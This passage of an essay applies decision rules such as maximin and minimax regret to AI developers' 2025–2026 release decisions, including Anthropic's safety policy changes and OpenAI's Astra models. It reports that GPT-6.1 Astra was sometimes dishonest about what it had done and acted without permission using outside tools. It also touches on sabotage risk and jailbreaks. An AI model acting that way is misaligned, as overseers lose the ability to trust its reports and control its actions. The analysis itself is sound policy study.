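A developer who consulted a small language model might get even more ambiguity-averse advice. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave several models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix of the two colors. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. When the researchers steered the models towards sadness with one of their techniques, Qwen3-4B and a version of Olmo3-7B moved closer to ambiguity neutrality.

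These are small open models, and the results may not carry over to the much stronger models a developer would probably consult in late 2026. But if an AI adviser's preference for known odds can depend on its emotional tone, the developer should ask it for arguments and evidence but not rely on it to decide how averse to ambiguity to be.

### Error or reasonable response?

Measuring ambiguity aversion, however precisely, does not settle whether officials should act on it. As Berger and Bosetti report, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion leads to irrational behaviour, such as avoiding information. The developer who would give up utility to avoid seeing an automated safety check behaves this way. On this view, people who show ambiguity aversion in experiments like Ellsberg's are making a mistake, and officials who find it in the public or in themselves should correct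 for it.

Itzhak Gilboa and several co-authors argue the opposite: a rational person can break Savage's axioms while understanding probability perfectly well, because expected utility theory requires more information than the person has. They call a choice *objectively rational* if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong.

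The coin-toss urn supports Gilboa's side by showing that many ambiguity-averse people can do the arithmetic. It doesn't show that their aversion is reasonable, since a person can calculate correctly and still follow a policy that makes them pay to remain ignorant. Ellsberg's report that people kept their choices after reflection is more relevant, because it suggests that those choices were subjectively rational. Raiffa answered that such people need more practice with the axioms, which can't be refuted by counting how many people persist.

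Subjective rationality is too weak a standard for a regulator, because it allows one official to withhold a model and another to release it, as long as neither can be persuaded by the other's arguments. A regulator who blocks a company's product, or exposes the public to its dangers, owes those affected reasons that could persuade someone who was undecided. A survey showing that 57.5% of officials share the regulator's attitude does not provide such a reason.

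### Why α cannot be read off from public attitudes

A regulator might nevertheless decide that α should reflect the public's attitude, which Farber describes as a balance between hopes and fears. The first problem is that the Dutch survey uses "α" for a different measure. Its average is 0.034, on a scale where zero means neutrality and positive values mean aversion. In α-maxmin, neutrality in Ellsberg's problems corresponds to one half. A regulator who put 0.034 into the α-maxmin formula would therefore choose full release in the running example, even though the survey found that people are slightly averse to ambiguity.

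The second problem would remain even if everyone used the same definition. One can infer α from people's choices only if one knows which probabilities they had in mind. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, the median participant considered the ten-colour bet on winning €20 as good as a known 12% chance. Kocher and colleagues did not ask participants what range of probabilities they had in mind. If participants thought that their colour could make up anything from 0% to 100% of the bag, then (1 − α) × 100% = 12%, and α is 0.88. If they thought that it made up between 0% and 20%, then (1 − α) × 20% = 12%, and α is 0.40. When p ranges from 0.01% to 10%, the developer withholds the model if α is 0.88 and chooses a limited release if α is 0.40.

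The experiments also differ from a release in ways that no formula corrects. Participants in the loss treatments could lose only the €20 they had just received. They could inspect the bag afterwards, and they knew every possible outcome in advance, whereas a release may cause harms that nobody has listed. The unlikely events had about a 10% chance of occurring, well above both break-even points in the release example. Berger and Bosetti cite some studies in which laboratory measures predicted behaviour outside the laboratory, but describe such evidence as relatively scarce.

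A regulator could avoid part of the problem by asking people about the release itself and stating the payoffs and the range for p in the question. Everyone would then consider the same range, and their answers would concern a catastrophe instead of €20. But the question would be hypothetical and about a danger they have never experienced, and they would probably still disagree. If they divided like the four Dutch types, about a quarter would want extra caution because the odds are unknown, and nearly as many would want less. A policy based on the average answer would be one that both groups reject. A person willing to draw from the unknown bag may also object to a company drawing from it on their behalf.

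## What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have made several decisions about frontier models without a credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and they have published their reasons. These decisions show what developers are willing to act on. They are weaker evidence of which decision rule a developer follows, because several rules often lead to the same choice and because companies publish their conclusions, not the arguments that led to them. For example, a decision may fit minimax regret even if nobody at the company calculated a regret.

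### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) linked dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model above that threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards instead of the usual ASL-2. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

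Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards but was applying them anyway. In the system card (a developer's published safety assessment) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the company reported that it had ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3 for Opus 4 and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

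The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related material, rewards for people who find ways around them, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's servers, so a thief copying a file as large as the weights would probably be noticed. Anthropic accepted moderately higher computing costs and some blocking of harmless requests. It said that acting early allowed it to develop and test the protections before it needed them. It also kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

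This is a precautionary threshold with the burden of proof on the developer. In Steel's terms, failing to rule out the capability satisfies the knowledge condition, and the remedy is a set of safeguards rather than a ban. But most of the other rules would also have recommended the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards in the release example lower the payoff of a safe full release from 10 to 9.5 and the loss in the dangerous state from 1,000 to 200. Full release with safeguards then has an expected utility of 9.5 − 209.5p, which is higher than without them when p is above about 0.06%. Between these two options, maximin, maxmin expected utility and minimax regret also favour the safeguards for p between 0.01% and 10%. Adopting safeguards that sacrifice so little therefore reveals little about which rule the developer used.

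The decision counts against one rule, maximin. With the example's payoffs, a developer following it would have withheld Opus 4, because even the guarded release could lose 200.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

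*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared in the month of the Opus 4 launch. Anthropic's own record of changes lists two that fit the accusation. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. In May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat depends on many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a *jailbreak* (a way of getting around the safeguards) than through theft by an employee.

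The second change took effect on 14 May, shortly before Anthropic activated the safeguards. Neither change made Opus 4 more dangerous, but a threshold doesn't constrain a company much if the company is willing to change its definition.

### The policy of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below one of the thresholds because it could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In the same notice, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out this capability was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

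Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) announced the new one and described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but nobody can tell whether it has crossed it. In biology, the main example, the company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

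Anthropic also said it made the change because governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and because a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. It cited a report in which RAND calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

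Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't, but it does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did.

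Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This resembles an expected-utility comparison without numbers. The company may also argue from marginal risk, the risk its models add to that from other developers' models. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how it compares with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, must approve the report.

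Harm that no option can prevent doesn't change regret or the ranking of options by expected utility, so Anthropic's reasoning is sound to that extent. But reviewers of developers' safety policies had already found that every release can pass a test of marginal risk while total risk keeps rising.

### Does pausing alone raise the total risk?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one careful developer stopped, others would go on training and releasing models with weaker protections, and the least careful of them would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to benefit the public. The world could end up more dangerous than if the careful developer had continued. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

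The argument can be right, but it depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose rivals' models have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful developer pauses. If the developer continues, its own models add one percentage point, but its research and example reduce the rivals' risk. Continuing lowers the total risk only if it cuts the rivals' risk by more than a tenth. If the rivals' risk is 2%, the cut has to be more than half. A developer can therefore strengthen its case for continuing by describing its rivals as reckless.

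A rival's conduct may be a good reason not to stop work altogether, but it is not by itself a reason to sell a particular model to everyone, since a developer can continue its research and give defenders access without doing so. In the variant of the release example with a rival, withholding was worse than limited release in both states, but limited release was still much better than full release at a 10% probability of danger.

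If every developer accepts the argument, nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer a general pause. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and has made some commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
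- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

Neither commitment applies to a close race in which nobody knows how careful the rivals are, which seems the most likely case. The 2025 policy required safeguards when Anthropic was uncertain about its own model, but these commitments let it proceed when it is uncertain about its competitors. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders cannot hold it to a pause it has promised only to consider.

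The definition of a model that can automate AI research has also changed. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI progress stayed at a constant pace, even one dramatically faster than it would be without AI. The company wants the threshold to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace gives less reason to expect. However, a model could now do most of a laboratory's research without triggering the strictest commitments if other sources of progress slowed down.

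Outside reviewers have questioned the new reports as well as the policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in the first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* summarises the company's conclusion as a "very low" risk of catastrophe and finds that the report does not adequately support it. METR could make this criticism because Anthropic gave it unpublished material, which few companies would do. But the policy requires an external review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need.

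### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this largely to the model's ability, shown in tests, to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because the same ability can help defenders repair flaws and attackers exploit them, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity.

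This was the most restrictive release decision Anthropic had made under any version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but according to a footnote, the policy did not require it. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The 2025 version had listed cyber operations as a capability to watch and mentioned phased release as a possible response.

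The choice resembles limited release in the example, but several rules would lead to it. If the tests had narrowed p to between 1% and 5%, limited release would have the highest expected utility of the three original options at every value in that range, so maxmin expected utility, α-maxmin and minimax regret over the range would all select it. Only plain maximin would still favour withholding, unless a rival's model would do more damage without the defenders' repairs. Full release with safeguards might have done even better, but Anthropic was still developing the safeguards it thought general access would need.

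In the same assessment, Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview could significantly help novices make known biological weapons, so it applied its classifiers anyway. It considered the risk from novel weapons low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if everyone had access to the model. It also concluded that the model would not dramatically speed up AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. This was partly because the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests, which left Anthropic to rely on trends and employees' impressions.

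Anthropic had also been cautious about its own use of the model, for the first time spending 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing wide use inside the company. In a separate risk update, it disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with this model, but judged that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable ones. The release example scores withholding at zero because it assumes that the model does no harm inside the company, which Anthropic did not take for granted.

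### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. The company did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly.

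*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a review for security specialists of the 186-page report, describes a second change. Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and now judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourably. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because the best tests no longer distinguished between models. METR's account of the February report gives the rating as "very low", so the two sources disagree about what it was in February.

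Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, but it attaches no probabilities to "low" and "very low", so these words are hard to connect to a decision. A change from 0.1% to 1% would switch the best option in the release example from full to limited release, while a change from 0.01% to 0.1% would leave it unchanged. A reader can tell that Anthropic became more worried, but not whether it came any closer to acting differently. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, notes that the report formalises only its account of misalignment and treats the other dangers more loosely.

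The gap in the classifiers has clearer implications. In the example, full release with safeguards was better than withholding for any p below about 4.5%. If there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are not working, the average loss in the dangerous state rises from 200 to 600, and the limit on p falls to about 1.6%. A developer that justifies a release by its safeguards should therefore treat their undetected failure as a possibility it cannot rule out.

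Anthropic did not have to reveal most of this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming, but his opinion of the company improved moderately because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and less openness about them. The decision to keep Model 2 in-house is harder to interpret. A company may do this because the model is dangerous, because it costs too much to run or because a better one is coming, and only the first reason would be evidence about the company's attitude to catastrophe.

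### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

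The tests confirmed the suspicion. On 3 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and released it the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had therefore strengthened its protections against harmful use. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and paying customers followed within days, while the strongest cyber capabilities remained restricted to a small group of trusted testers.

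OpenAI slowed down when it was unsure about the capability and released the model once it was sure. A model with a dangerous capability is not necessarily in the example's "dangerous" state, which also requires an attacker to get past the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. The delay gave OpenAI time to build protections for a capability it now understood better. This fits both the argument for waiting when information is on the way and a threshold that requires safeguards instead of forbidding release.

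OpenAI had said in August, before the test results were in, that it would eventually release Astra, so the tests could change only the release date and the safeguards. That gave them some value, but less than if a bad enough result could have led the company to withhold the model.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI did withhold a model. Zeff (2026) reports in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside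 tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Published accounts differ on whether OpenAI cancelled or delayed the release. Zeff reports that OpenAI scrapped it and turned to the safety of later, more capable models. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also reports that the company would not release the model. An Associated Press story published by NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), calls the decision a delay. It adds that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like a trade-off than a fixed limit.

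OpenAI based this decision on regressions it had measured rather than on a danger it could not rule out. But it had not measured the probability of a catastrophe. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and points out that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The car comparison is a little too favourable to the testers, because engineers know far more about the consequences of brake failure than anyone knows about the consequences of a dishonest AI agent.

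OpenAI also gave up less by withholding than the developer in the example would, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement. Suppose the new model would have added 2 units of benefit and still risked an extra loss of 1,000. Full release is then better than withholding only if p is below about 0.2%, compared with about 1% when the benefit is 10, so maximizing expected utility could mean withholding even at quite a low probability of catastrophe. The small benefit also brings this case closer than most releases to Rawls's second condition for maximin, that the decision maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

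OpenAI appears to have compared the new model with the old one, which avoids the need for an absolute estimate. This is practical, but the result depends on the baseline. GPT-6.1 might have passed with the same scores if GPT-6 Astra had been less honest. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warns in the same collection of reactions that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault may not remove the fault. Passing those tests would therefore be weak evidence that a successor is safe, and OpenAI would need to show that the improvement extends to situations it did not train for.

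### Measured findings and ignorance

| Decision | Main basis | What the developer gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards | Ignorance about help with weapons | Some computing power and some harmless requests |
| Claude Mythos Preview: selected partners only | Measured cyber capability | General sales of its most capable model |
| GPT-6 Astra in August: more tests | Ignorance about cyber capability | Time, and some internal work |
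| GPT-6 Astra in September: staged release | Measured cyber capability | Wide access to the strongest cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: no release | Measured regressions in honesty and in staying within authorisation | The improvement over a model already on sale |

In these cases, developers added safeguards and ran more tests when they did not know how dangerous a model was, and restricted who could use it when they had measured evidence of danger. Neither developer permanently gave up a large benefit only because it could not rule out a catastrophe. Five decisions by two companies are a small sample, and companies may have abandoned other models without announcing it. But developers would probably act this way if they required positive evidence of danger before accepting a large loss of revenue.

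The pattern also explains why the decisions reveal so little about the rules. The rules agree when a precaution has small downsides, and they largely agree when tests have narrowed the range of p. They disagree most when the range is wide and the precaution has large downsides, as in the original example with p between 0.01% and 10%. In that example, a developer following maxmin expected utility withholds the model, while one following minimax regret over the range makes a limited release. No public decision from these two years clearly fits that case.

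Plain maximin is the exception, because a developer that followed it and believed withholding was safe would have released none of these models to anyone. But Anthropic and OpenAI may have thought withholding was unsafe because of their rivals, as Anthropic's policy suggests. In that case their releases are compatible even with maximin, so one can't rule out maximin without knowing what they believed about their rivals.

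### What the companies do not publish

Under Anthropic's policy, staff draft each Risk Report and collect internal criticism, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the trust receive both the report and the criticism. At least 200 employees see the full report, but the public sees a redacted version, and the policy does not require the company to publish the criticism. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone argued for a different decision or what alternatives the company considered. The alternatives matter for minimax regret because its recommendation can depend on options the company rejected.

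Even less is public about how OpenAI decided on GPT-6.1 Astra. Barez welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how the company made it. Barez also wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions do not depend on a voluntary process.

A developer could reveal much more about its rule by stating what would have changed its decision. For example, if OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same test results but much greater benefits, it was not applying a fixed limit. Similarly, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview depended on its competitors as well as on the model's capabilities if the company would have sold the model to everyone once a rival was about to release an equally capable one.
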